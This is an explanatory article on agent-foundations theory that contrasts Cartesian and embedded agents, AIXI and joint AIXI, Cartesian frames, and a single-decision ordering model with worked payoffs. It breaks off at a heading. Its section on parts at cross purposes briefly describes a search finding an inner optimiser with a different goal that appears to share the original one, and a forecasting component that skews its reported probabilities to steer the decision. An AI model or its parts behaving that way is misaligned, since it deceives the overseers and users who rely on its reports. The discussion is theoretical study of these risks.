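# Modelling an agent as a single decision: the Cartesian agent that acts once and loses its state

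## Agents outside the world and agents inside it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers in the field of agent foundations try to define agents mathematically and work out how they should choose. One model in the field reduces the agent to a single decision: a process outside the world receives some information, chooses once and stops, and keeps no state that could matter later. No real agent fits that description. Whether the model is still useful depends on the older question of whether a theory should place the agent outside its environment or inside it.

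### Choosing by expected utility

An action is something an agent can choose to do. Each action can lead to different outcomes, each with some probability, and a utility function assigns every outcome a number, higher for the ones the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome.

Suppose a walker rates a dry walk without an umbrella at 1, a dry walk with one at 0.8 and a soaking at 0.2, and the chance of rain is 30%. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.76. Taking it gives 0.8 for certain, so the walker should take it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the rule as

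$$\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{e} P_a(e)\,u(e)$$

Here *a* is an action, *e* is an outcome, *u* is the utility function, and *P<sub>a</sub>(e)* is the probability of *e* if the agent takes *a*. The rule picks the action with the largest sum, but it doesn't specify the probabilities *P<sub>a</sub>*. It is usually clear what these should be for an agent outside the world but often unclear for an agent inside it, and this causes much of the difficulty.

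A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. Taking an umbrella on Tuesday is one action that could follow from a policy of taking it whenever the forecast mentions rain. An agent's state is everything inside it that could affect a later decision, such as its memory, beliefs and code. The formal model in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* keeps this state strictly separate from the environment's state. An action changes the environment, the environment returns an observation, and the observation changes the agent's internal state.

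### The Cartesian agent and AIXI

That separation is central to the Cartesian picture, which is named after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances. Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the usual formalisation as two Turing machines (idealised computers), one for the agent and one for the environment. The agent's outputs go to the environment, the environment computes what the agent senses next, and nothing else passes between them.

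Everitt and colleagues, who call such a model "dualistic", note that the agent can affect its environment only by acting, and that the environment can respond to nothing about the agent except its actions. An environment that could inspect the agent's code would violate the second restriction even if the agent never acted. Both restrictions hold well enough for a program playing chess or Go, which in their view explains why the assumption is so common in AI research.

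The standard formal case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent. It exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an unknown environment up to a final step *m*, and at step *k* it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the environment. It takes actions as input and outputs observations *o* and rewards *r*, and *U* is the universal machine that runs it. The sum on the right includes only programs whose output matches the history. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. The bracket contains the total reward. The alternating maxima and sums on the left represent planning: for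 each action AIXI might take, it averages over the observations and rewards that could follow, assumes it will then respond as well as possible, and so on to the last step.

If *k* is the last step, the chain reduces to one maximum and one sum. This is the expected-utility rule again, with rewards as utilities and the weighted programs giving *P<sub>a</sub>* up to a constant factor, so in this respect a single decision is the smallest case of AIXI.

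Nobody can run AIXI, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter's retrospective, describes it as a formal definition more than an algorithm, since a computer could only approach its choices in the limit. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, explains that AIXI's actions are inputs to the environment. The environment model assigns them no probability, so AIXI predicts everything except its own actions.

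Some papers use "embedded" and "Cartesian" in other senses. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's introduction to the theory, describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, meaning only that the two interact. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) applies "Cartesian" to a boundary inside an AI system, between a language model and the software that runs it.

### Alexei and Emmy

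*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the contrast through two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. If he doesn't know which game he is playing, he can hold every game it might be, and he knows what each would do with any input. He doesn't have to think about himself. He may press a button to learn about the game, but this doesn't change how he thinks.

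Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into, because her action is itself a fact about that world. The world can also affect her other than through her senses. Arbital's examples are a mushroom that makes a person think differently and an anvil that a person drops on their own head. The anvil destroys the observer rather than giving it a very bad observation.

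Demski and Garrabrant list four differences. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of parts similar to the things around her. They use these differences to divide the subject into four problems, but warn that the problems overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she is made of parts, and a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, in which case her input and output channels are not well defined.

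Without channels, nothing gives the outcome as a function of the action, so it is unclear what choosing the best action means. They call this the problem of decision theory. In their simplest example, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. If the agent knows its own workings well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero, and the ordinary formula for the expected result conditional on taking the $5 divides zero by zero.

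Agents that reason by proof can do worse. Suppose an agent searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it proves the sentence "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0", it takes the $5 and gets 5, so the first half of the sentence is true. The second half is also true, because in logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the smaller bill. It makes only one decision, so acting once doesn't prevent this error. Alexei avoids it because his own choice isn't among the facts he reasons about.

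Emmy's size raises the problem of embedded world-models, which is how an agent can form good beliefs about a world too big to fit inside it. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of complete hypotheses and rules out those that conflict with observation. Its stronger guarantees hold only if the starting collection includes the true hypothesis. Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis, because an exact model of her world would have to include an exact model of Emmy.

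An embedded agent that can improve itself faces the problem of robust delegation, which is how to create a more capable successor that will reliably pursue the original agent's goals. The successor can be the agent's own future self. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, and that keeping its goals intact over time differs little from building another agent that shares them.

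Because Emmy is made of parts, there is also the problem of subsystem alignment, which is keeping an agent's parts from working against one another or against the whole. For example, an agent that wants to save the world and needs money to do it might start a sub-agent that cares only about money.

AIXI shows how hard it is to move an agent from outside the world to inside it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the first AIXI's hypotheses no longer include the true environment. They cover only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI can't be approximated that way. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct repair, which lets a single universal prior predict the agent's actions along with everything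 else. They prove that for some sequences of actions the repaired predictor never settles on the right answer, even in an environment that just returns each action as the reward. This is a worst-case result, and the agent might never produce such a sequence. A standard rescaling of the prior also restores learning in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter favour an earlier construction that puts agent and environment on the same level of computability, though it too assumes unlimited computing power.

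### Why theorists keep a false assumption

An idealisation is an assumption that theorists know to be false and keep because it isolates a question. School physics, for example, assumes a frictionless slope, which nobody has built, to isolate what gravity contributes to the motion. Demski and Garrabrant describe a programmer who complains that a theorist's model would take far too long to run. The theorist replies that the model was meant for understanding something that will also matter for programs people do run, not for running.

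They side with the theorist, but they add that the feature that makes a model hard to compute sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it represents. In their view, we can learn from AIXI only about the part of realistic agency that resembles Bayesian learning, because embedded agents also face problems that differ in kind from the one AIXI solves. A better approximation to AIXI wouldn't solve those problems.

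*action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, is more favourable to the simple model. It orders theories of rationality by how much they simplify. Classical decision theory simplifies most: it ignores the decider's internal details, treats the decider as separate from the rest of the universe and looks for the best action. Theories of the best policy simplify less and cover cases where facts about the policy may leak into the world. A theory of the best agent to build would simplify least, but nobody has one. The essay recommends starting with the classical assumptions and correcting them where they fail, because it expects them to hold fairly well most of the time in universes like ours. This is a judgement that the essay doesn't test, but economics, finance and reinforcement learning have long relied on classical decision theory. The essay also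 acknowledges that classical theory, if carelessly extended to a series of choices, assumes the decider will have full control over the later ones, even though someone may be exhausted or poisoned by then.

### One decision

The one-decision agent avoids that weakness because it has no later choices. It is a Cartesian agent that receives its information, makes one decision, halts and loses its state. Alexei presses one button and then ceases to exist, so he has no future self to trust or mislead and no memory for the game to tamper with. This leaves an ordinary decision problem, with a list of actions, a probability for each outcome under each action, and a utility function. The closest concrete proposal is the "one-shot AI" of *one shot ai delegating embedded agency and decision theory*, a program that runs once, outputs one action and stops. The post contrasts it with "continuous AI", which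 keeps acting and observing, typically while it learns.

Acting once and standing outside the world are separate assumptions, and plenty of work makes only one of them. AIXI stands outside the world and acts many times. Everitt and colleagues note that earlier work on agents inside their environments concentrated on one-shot problems. The famous example is Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice. *You Only Get One Shot*, a short post on embedded agency, uses the single action to argue for the embedded picture. It proposes treating a lasting agent as a string of "actor-moments", each of which acts once and then becomes part of the world's history. On that view, updating one's memory is a mild form of building a successor. Like an actor-moment, the one-decision agent acts once, but it also has a Cartesian boundary, and no similar agent follows it.

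The phrase "one-shot" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it usually refers to the number of examples. A one-shot learner gets a single training example, or a single worked example in its prompt. In the discussion under *You Only Get One Shot*, a reply to a reader's objection said that the title meant one action, one chance, and that the term was perhaps a poor choice. The two senses are independent. A language model that has seen one worked example may take hundreds of actions, and a one-decision agent may base its only choice on any amount of data.

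An agent that makes only one decision need not be short-sighted. A chess program picks one move at a time, but its training rewards the result of the whole game. Similarly, a one-decision agent can have a utility function that ranks outcomes a century away.

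## The assumptions of the one-decision model

Suppose a sealed process has to order stock for a shop. It reads some information, prints either "order A" or "order B" on a slip of paper, then shuts down and loses its memory. The coming season can go one of two ways, state 1 or state 2. After reading its input, the process gives state 1 a probability of 0.7 and state 2 a probability of 0.3. The payoffs are:

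| | State 1 (0.7) | State 2 (0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Order B | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |

Order A is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7. Order B is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8, or 5.2, so the process should print A. The arithmetic is this easy only because the description takes five things for granted:

1. The inputs and outputs are fixed. The process learns only what its input contains, affects the world only through the slip, and treats its own choice of slip as free.
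2. The world doesn't reach into the computation. Nothing outside the process reads, copies, predicts or alters what goes on inside it.
3. The process acts exactly once.
4. It then halts and loses its state, so nothing it carried inside can affect a later decision.
5. The record doesn't matter. The printer may keep a log and warm the room, but no payoff depends on either.

An agent can satisfy some of these assumptions without the others. Everitt and colleagues study agents with a fixed lifetime of many steps, which presumably halt at the end of it but act more than once. A process that prints one slip and then stays switched on with its memory intact has acted once without halting. *what makes a theory of intelligence useful*, the sequel to *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, acknowledges that theories can simplify along more than one axis, including how firmly they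 separate the agent from its environment and whether they deal with truly sequential situations.

### What each assumption removes

The assumptions bear very unevenly on the four problems of embedded agency:

| Assumption | Decision theory | Embedded world-models | Robust delegation | Subsystem alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs and outputs | Reduces | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Reduces |
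| World doesn't reach in | Removes the rest | Reduces | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Exactly one action | Leaves alone | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Halt with loss of state | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Reduces | Reduces |
| Record doesn't matter | Leaves alone | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |

Decision theory is the only problem that disappears. Fixed inputs and outputs supply the function from actions to outcomes that an embedded agent lacks, since each slip in each state leads to one payoff. But the assumption has to cover how the agent reasons as well as how it is connected to the world. In the example with the $5 and $10 bills, the output channel is clean, because the world simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The proof-searching agent still takes the smaller bill because it reasons about its own source code. The ordering process avoids this error because it treats the slip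 as an input to the world and doesn't search for proofs about which slip it will print.

Copies and predictors are still a difficulty. If a second shop runs the same program on the same information, both shops will get the same slip, although nothing connects the two machines. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one of two identical agents should act as if it were controlling both, and answer that it depends on where the agent draws the boundary around itself. The second assumption removes the remaining difficulty by ruling out the second shop and anyone who has predicted the slip. Acting once doesn't help here, since Newcomb's problem involves only one choice, and neither does halting.

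Halting matters for robust delegation because an agent that persists has to rely on its future self. *Robust Delegation* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two opposite ways this can go wrong. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, a consequence of Löb's theorem known as the Löbian obstacle. Agents that trust their future selves for no reason tend to be consistent, but they may fall into the procrastination paradox, putting a task off forever because they can always do it later.

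The ordering process faces neither difficulty, because it has no later self to trust and no later chance to place the order. Limiting the process to a single action wouldn't guarantee this unless it also halted, because someone could put a new question to a process that was still running. The fifth assumption rules out a later program learning from the printer's log and continuing the first one's work.

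However, MIRI treats the construction of another agent as part of the same problem, and a process that halts can still do this, since the slip could contain a program for someone to run. Delegation also happens earlier, when someone builds the process to do the ordering. If the shopkeeper cares about something the payoffs omit, the process can satisfy all five assumptions and still print the wrong order.

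### A world larger than the agent

The one-decision agent must still model a world larger than itself. Under the second assumption, though, it does not have to model itself, which is the most paradoxical part of this task. Nothing in the shop's season depends on how the process computes, so the process can leave itself out of its model. It can also leave out whatever follows from the log, and its own later choices, because it has none.

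The season still has its weather, fashions and suppliers, and the process may be a small computer, since none of the five assumptions specifies the agent's size. Alexei avoids this difficulty because Demski and Garrabrant stipulate that he can hold every possible game in his head. They say his separation from the game helps make this possible, but it doesn't guarantee it.

Someone had already reduced the world to two columns before the process began calculating, and the table of payoffs hides the problem this creates. The statistician Leonard Savage called such a reduced problem a small world, where the agent knows what the states, acts and outcomes are, unlike in a large world. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) express Savage's difficulty by asking what guarantees that the best act in the small world is also the best act in the larger one.

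None of the five assumptions guarantees that the model describes the states finely enough. Suppose state 1 covers two finer states, one with probability 0.4, in which order A pays 10, and one with probability 0.3, in which a supplier fails and order A pays only 2. Order B still pays 4 in both. Order A is now worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.6, which is less than the 5.2 from order B. The process followed the expected-utility rule correctly in the small world but printed the wrong slip. One response is to keep refining the description of the decision problem, an approach that Garrabrant and his co-authors attribute to the philosopher James Joyce.

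Limited computing power causes a further difficulty that Alexei doesn't face. A real process might have a complete description of the supply chain but too little time to work out what it implies. The 10 in the table would then be a guess about the result of a calculation that the process can't finish. Making such guesses requires combining logic with probability, which Demski and Garrabrant list among the open problems, and a sealed process needs this as much as any other.

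Acting once makes the modelling easier because the process only has to rank two orders. Order A ranks higher whenever the probability of state 1 exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57, so a crude estimate of that probability will often be good enough. But the process receives no information about how the season turned out, so it can't correct a bad model.

### Parts at cross purposes

The parts of a one-decision agent can still work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant worry that any search through a space of possibilities rich enough to contain agents may find an optimiser with a different goal, which would have a reason to appear to share the original one. A one-decision agent could run such a search during the long computation that produces its single output.

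Suppose the process contains a forecasting component that, through an accident of its training, favours order B. It can change the decision by reporting a probability of 0.55 for state 1 instead of 0.7. Order A then appears to be worth 5.5 and order B 5.8, so the rest of the process prints B, even though it does its arithmetic correctly. Under the original probabilities, B is worth 1.8 less to the shop than A. Sealing the process off from outside interference wouldn't prevent this, because the forecasting component is part of the process.

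Four of the assumptions do limit the damage the forecaster can cause. It can affect the world only through the slip, it has one opportunity, it can't wait for a better one, and it can't leave a message for anyone in the log. With two possible slips, the worst it can do is get the wrong stock ordered. If it printed a thousand-page plan instead, it would have far more ways to do harm, even though the plan would still be a single action.

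The usual Cartesian picture avoids this problem by treating the agent as indivisible. In Demski and Garrabrant's description, Alexei never has to worry about any subroutines he might run. A theorist can add indivisibility to the one-decision model as a sixth assumption, but it doesn't follow from the other five.

### The one-shot decision problem

The oldest formal version of the model is the one-shot decision problem. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent takes one action *a* from a finite set and receives one percept *e* from another finite set. A utility function assigns the percept a payoff *u*(*e*) between 0 and 1. They note that decision theorists usually call the percept an outcome. "Outcome" suits the one-decision agent better, because the agent may have halted before it receives anything, and the payoff measures how good the result is whether or not anyone perceives it.

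The environment also contains a hidden state *s*. This is information that the agent can't get at when it decides, but which may influence both the decision and the outcome. The probabilities fit together as

$$P(s,a,e)=P(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,P(e\mid s,a)$$

In the shop example, *s* is the kind of season, *a* is the slip and *e* is the result for the business. The first factor, *P*(*s*), gives the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The last factor gives the result, which the order and the state fully determine in this example. Dividing the payoffs by 10 brings them into the required range, so the two orders are worth 0.7 and 0.52, and order A is still better.

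The middle factor, *P*(*a* | *s*), is the probability of each slip given the hidden state, and the second assumption applies to it. If the world doesn't reach into the computation, this factor is the same for every *s*, so the choice of slip reveals nothing about the season. The probability of each outcome under each action is then

$$P_a(e)=\sum_{s}P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a)$$

This supplies the quantity that the expected-utility rule needs but doesn't specify. The formula doesn't use the probability that the process will print A, so the process needs no beliefs about its own behaviour. It therefore can't encounter the division by zero that stops an agent that is certain of its own choice.

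The process may well read a sales forecast before it decides, and then its slip will be linked to the season through the forecast. The model allows for this because 0.7 and 0.3 are the probabilities after the process has read its input. The assumption excludes any link that remains once the input has been taken into account. Everitt and colleagues point out that if such a link remains, the ordinary rule no longer applies directly, because *P<sub>a</sub>* is unspecified. Causal and evidential decision theory specify it in different ways.

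### One step of a Cartesian world model

The one-shot problem has no place for the agent's internal state, so it can't express what losing that state means. A Cartesian world model can. It has environmental states, internal states, actions and observations, and each time step runs through four functions:

1. The function *decide* takes the agent's internal state *i* and returns an action *a*.
2. The function *execute* takes the environment's state *e* and the action, and gives the probabilities for the environment's next state *e*′.
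3. The function *observe* takes *e*′ and the action, and gives the probabilities for the observation *o* that the agent receives.
4. The function *orient* takes *o* and *i*, and gives the probabilities for the agent's next internal state *i*′.

(Here *e* stands for a state of the environment, not an outcome as in the one-shot problem.) In the full model, *i*′ goes back into *decide* and the cycle starts again. If the model stops after one step, nothing uses *i*′, so replacing *observe* and *orient* with any other functions would not change the agent's best action. The agent can therefore lose its internal state after acting without doing any worse. Anything the process has read must already be part of *i* when the step begins.

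This holds on two conditions. First, the utility function must rank states of the environment. Cartesian world models also allow agents that value their own internal states or their observations. An agent that wanted to end up in a contented internal state would care about *i*′ and count wiping its memory as a bad outcome. Second, *e*′ must stand for everything that follows from the action, up to the end of the season or the century. If *e*′ covered only the moment after the slip left the printer, the two orders would look equally good.

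With a single step, it also doesn't matter whether the agent chooses an action or a policy, as long as its *decide* function affects the world only through the action it returns. The agent could wait until it is in state *i* and pick the best action, or it could pick the best *decide* function in advance, and both methods would lead to the same action. If someone outside the agent can inspect the function, the two methods may lead to different actions.

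### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) starts from even less. A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world to every pair:

$$C=(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{E},\cdot),\qquad \cdot:\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E}\to W$$

For the shop, the agent's options are the two slips, the environment's options are the two states, and the function gives a two-by-two table. Each cell is a whole world, such as the one in which the process orders A and the season goes the second way. Applying a utility function to these worlds recovers the payoffs of 10, 0, 4 and 8. The probabilities of the columns must be supplied separately, because Garrabrant intends frames to describe what an agent could do, not what it does or should do.

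Garrabrant derives inputs and outputs from the table, so they aren't part of the definition either. An agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can prevent it if some row contains only worlds where it is false. An agent that can do both controls the fact. The ordering process controls what the slip says. It can ensure a payoff of at least 4 by printing B, but it can neither ensure nor prevent a payoff of at least 8.

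A third column could represent a power failure before the process starts. Both rows would lead to the same world in that column, so the process would no longer control what is written on the slip. It could only ensure that either A is written on the slip or the power fails. Garrabrant makes the same point with a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. The model's fixed output therefore depends on leaving such columns out.

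The model represents observation by giving the agent more rows, or options. Suppose the process can see the state of the season before it prints. It can then also print A in state 1 and B in state 2, or do the reverse. The first option has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8, or 9.4, and the second has 2.8, so seeing the state raises the best expected payoff from 7 to 9.4. In Garrabrant's definition, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when the fact is false.

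It follows that an agent can't observe a fact that it controls, provided the environment has at least one option. If the process could observe what was printed on its own slip, it would need an option that prints B if the slip has A on it and A if the slip has B on it, and no such option can exist. Garrabrant takes this as a hint of an order in time, in which the facts an agent can observe come before the facts it can control. The one-decision model assumes that order, with the input first and the slip second.

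Frames don't require the model's other assumptions. A row can stand for everything an agent does over a year, just as a row in a game theorist's table can stand for a complete strategy in a game with many moves. Whether behaviour counts as one action also depends on how it is described. *You Only Get One Shot*, which also builds on agents that act once, leaves open what counts as an act and how long a moment lasts.

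A table doesn't show that the computation is sealed, either. Garrabrant and colleagues introduce these tables with the example of Newcomb's problem, in which the contents of a box depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Its table has two rows and two columns, like the shop's. The two problems differ in whether the probabilities of the columns should change with the row, but a frame contains no probabilities, so the tables don't show this difference.

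Frames make it possible to use a Cartesian boundary without believing that it is real. Garrabrant treats the division between agent and environment as one of many ways to carve up the same set of complete worlds. One frame for the shop puts the boundary around the process, so the shopkeeper's decision to follow the slip belongs to the environment. Another puts the shopkeeper inside the agent, so ignoring the slip is one of the agent's own options. Swapping the rows and columns makes the season the agent and the process its environment. In all of these frames, the process is a machine on a desk in the shop. Calling it separate from its environment specifies which frame is in use, without claiming that the machine is outside the world. Garrabrant hopes to keep what is useful in the dualistic picture while treating it as an approximation with known limits.

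The set of worlds can also be more or less detailed. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, worlds specify whether Amy has a sandwich for lunch but not the colour of her socks. A function from detailed worlds to coarser ones turns any frame over the first set into a frame over the second. Suppose the process can print order A at 9:01 or at 9:02, and only the time in the printer's log differs. The two options are rows with different worlds in the detailed frame, but they become duplicates in a frame that leaves out the log. Garrabrant and colleagues count two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. The fifth assumption amounts to using the coarser frame, which leaves the decision unchanged as long as any worlds it merges have the same payoff.

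## Treating the record of the decision as noise

When the ordering process shuts down, it loses its state, but traces of what it did remain in the shop. The printer's log holds the letter on the slip and the time of printing. The shopkeeper remembers the slip. The computation has warmed the room slightly, and the ink roller has a faint impression of the last letter. The record is every trace of the decision except its intended effect, so it includes all of these but not the delivery of stock, which was the purpose of the order.

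Noise is variation that a model leaves unexplained because it doesn't affect anything the model is used to study. Calling the record noise means only that the traces don't affect payoffs, even though they exist and a curious person could learn from them. Payoffs differ between problems, so the same trace can be noise in one and not in another. The warmth of the room is normally irrelevant to the choice between two orders, but it would matter if it could melt chocolate on the shelf beside the computer.

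### Two conditions

There are two things a theorist might mean by calling the record noise. For convenience, call them the strong condition and the weak condition. Under the strong condition, the record is statistically independent of the action. Writing *a* for the action and *r* for the record,

$$P(r\mid a)=P(r)$$

so nobody could use the record to guess what the slip said. The warmth of the room may meet this condition, if printing A takes exactly as much computation as printing B. The log doesn't meet it, and neither does the shopkeeper's memory. Hardly any real decision would meet it for the whole record, since people usually want to know what their machines have done.

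Under the weak condition, the record may reveal the action, but given the action it tells nothing further about anything the utility depends on. If *x* stands for those things, then

$$P(x\mid a,r)=P(x\mid a)$$

As before, these are the probabilities after the process has read its input. A log that contains only the letter meets the weak condition, because someone who knows that the slip says A learns nothing from a log entry that says A. The weak condition fails if the log also shows that the printer jammed and the slip came out an hour late. A late order may miss the delivery van, so the log helps even someone who knows the letter to predict the payoff.

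Despite the labels, the strong condition doesn't imply the weak one. Damp air smudges an inked A as much as an inked B, so the smudge is independent of the slip. But if damp air predicts a wet season, and the process had no humidity reading, the smudge contains information about the payoff.

The weak condition also has a gap, because it can hold even when the log affects the outcome. An exact copy of the letter adds no information to the letter, so a log of this kind passes the test even if a competitor reads it every night and acts on it. The competitor's reaction is a predictable result of the action, so *P*(*x* | *a*) should already include it. The weak condition therefore allows a theorist to drop the log as a separate variable, but not to ignore what people do after reading it. A stricter test is to imagine that someone alters the log by hand after the slip has left the printer. If that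 would change nothing the utility depends on, the log doesn't matter.

### A reader of the log

Suppose a competitor reads the log with probability *q* before the season starts. If the log says A, the competitor cuts prices, which lowers the shop's payoff by 4 in either state. If it says B, the competitor does nothing. Order A is now worth

$$0.7\,(10-4q)+0.3\,(0-4q)=7-4q$$

and order B is still worth 5.2. The two are equal when *q* is 0.45, and above that the process should print B. With a 10% chance of a reader, order A is worth 6.6 and still wins. With an 80% chance it is worth only 3.8.

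The competitor breaks the assumption that the record doesn't matter, but ordinary decision theory can handle this. The competitor's lower prices are a consequence of printing A, just as sales are, so the theorist can include them in the payoffs. With Cartesian frames, this means going back to a more detailed set of worlds, in which a log that has been read and one that hasn't are different outcomes.

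The same arithmetic gives the value of a shredder. If *q* is 0.2, destroying the log raises the best available payoff from 6.2 to 7, so a shredder is worth 0.8. If *q* is above 0.45, it is worth 1.8, because the shop would otherwise choose order B. Treating the log as noise means estimating that 4*q* is small compared with the gap of 1.8 between the two orders. The estimate can be somewhat wrong without changing the slip.

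A log that reveals how the process decides causes a harder problem. Suppose the shop belongs to a chain, and ten other shops will run the same program on the same forecast tomorrow. A supplier reads the program's code in the log overnight, works out that the program will order A, and charges each of the ten shops 3 more, or 30 in total. If the program were going to order B, the supplier would charge nothing extra.

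The code in the log is the same whichever slip the first process prints. Adding the supplier to the payoffs of that slip therefore subtracts 30 from both rows, which leaves −23 for A and −24.8 for B, so A still leads by 1.8. But the owner of the chain, choosing one program for all eleven shops, would compare 11 × 7 − 30 = 47 for A with 11 × 5.2 = 57.2 for B, and would want the program that prints B.

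One could get the owner's answer by charging the 30 to order A alone, but this wrongly assumes that the letter on one slip determines what the supplier finds in the code. The cost depends on the rule that the program follows, which the payoffs of a single act can't represent. In this example the supplier acts after the first slip appears, but someone who had read the code earlier could act before then.

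### The cost of an unexplained action

In the algorithmic theory behind AIXI, a world-model is a program, and it keeps its weight only if it predicts the whole history well, including any part it treats as noise. Suppose the history includes a 20-bit action, so that there are 1,048,576 possible actions. A world-model that doesn't contain the agent can't predict which one will appear. It can spread its probability evenly, which gives the actual action a probability of 2<sup>−20</sup>, or its code can include the 20 bits, which makes the program longer and reduces its weight by the same factor. Either way, its weight falls by a factor of about a million. A world-model that computes the agent can predict the action and avoids this loss.

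Computing the agent may take extra code, though. If describing the agent takes 10,000 more bits, the model that contains it starts with a penalty factor of 2<sup>−10,000</sup> and needs 500 actions of 20 bits each to make up for it. If the agent acts only once, leaving the action unexplained takes far fewer bits. But if the model's physics and starting conditions already produce the agent with almost no extra code, a single action favours the model that computes the agent by a factor of about a million. So a theorist can't justify treating the action as noise just because there is only one decision.

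AIXI's world-models take actions as inputs and so never pay this price, but those of an agent that predicts its own actions do.

### Joint AIXI

The repaired AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter study, which they call "joint AIXI", is such an agent. Its single universal mixture covers actions and percepts (observations and rewards) alike. If *h* is the history so far and *a* is the action under consideration, Bayes' rule gives the *i*-th world-model the weight

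$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the model's initial weight, *ν<sub>i</sub>*(*ha*) is the probability it gives to the history followed by the action, and *ξ*(*ha*) is the whole mixture's probability for the same sequence. Because the numerator includes the action, a world-model that gave the action a high probability gains weight, and one that treated it as noise loses weight. As a result, merely considering a different action changes which models dominate the forecast.

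For example, suppose the ordering process has two world-models with equal weight. One treats the slip as a coin toss and gives state 1 a probability of 0.6. The other simulates the process, predicts A with probability 0.99, and gives state 1 a probability of 0.8. Together they give state 1 a probability of 0.7, as before. When the process considers printing A, the second model's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.66 and the probability of state 1 rises to 0.73. When it considers printing B, the second model's weight drops to about 0.02 and the probability of state 1 falls to 0.60. The process therefore values order A at 7.33 and order B at 5.58, although the slip has no influence on the season.

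Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule of choosing the action with the best expected outcome, given both what the action reveals and what it causes. Here the action is evidence about which world-model is right.

Wyeth and Hutter's negative result adapts a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about binary sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. The pattern is simple, but the universal mixture can fail to learn it. As Kusum explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), the proof uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the free bits (the ones that aren't repeats) so that, again and again, the predictor gives the correct repeated bit a probability that stays clearly below 1. In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the free bits are the agent's actions and the repeated bits are its rewards.

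For such a sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's own mixture keeps this probability above a fixed positive number, because it includes the environment that returns each action as the reward, and that world-model always predicts the reward correctly. So the joint mixture fails to match AIXI's on some sequences, even allowing for a constant factor. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture also fails to match the joint one on some sequences.

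They assume the worst about the actions because they have little other information. Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its world-models can compute, so none of those models generates the history.

The universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. The rescaling divides these probabilities by their total, which restores learning in deterministic environments whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

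Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that doesn't penalise models for failing to predict actions. It turns each world-model into an environment that takes actions as given, then adjusts the weights only for how well each environment predicted the percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture does at least as well as the mixtures used by AIXI and joint AIXI on every sequence. Wyeth and Hutter don't analyse an agent that uses it, but it is probably the closest formal counterpart to treating the action as noise without that penalty.

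All the theorems about learning concern convergence over endless sequences, so they don't apply to an agent that takes only one action. The weight formula still applies, because it holds for the first action as well as later ones.

### Predictors that can model the agent

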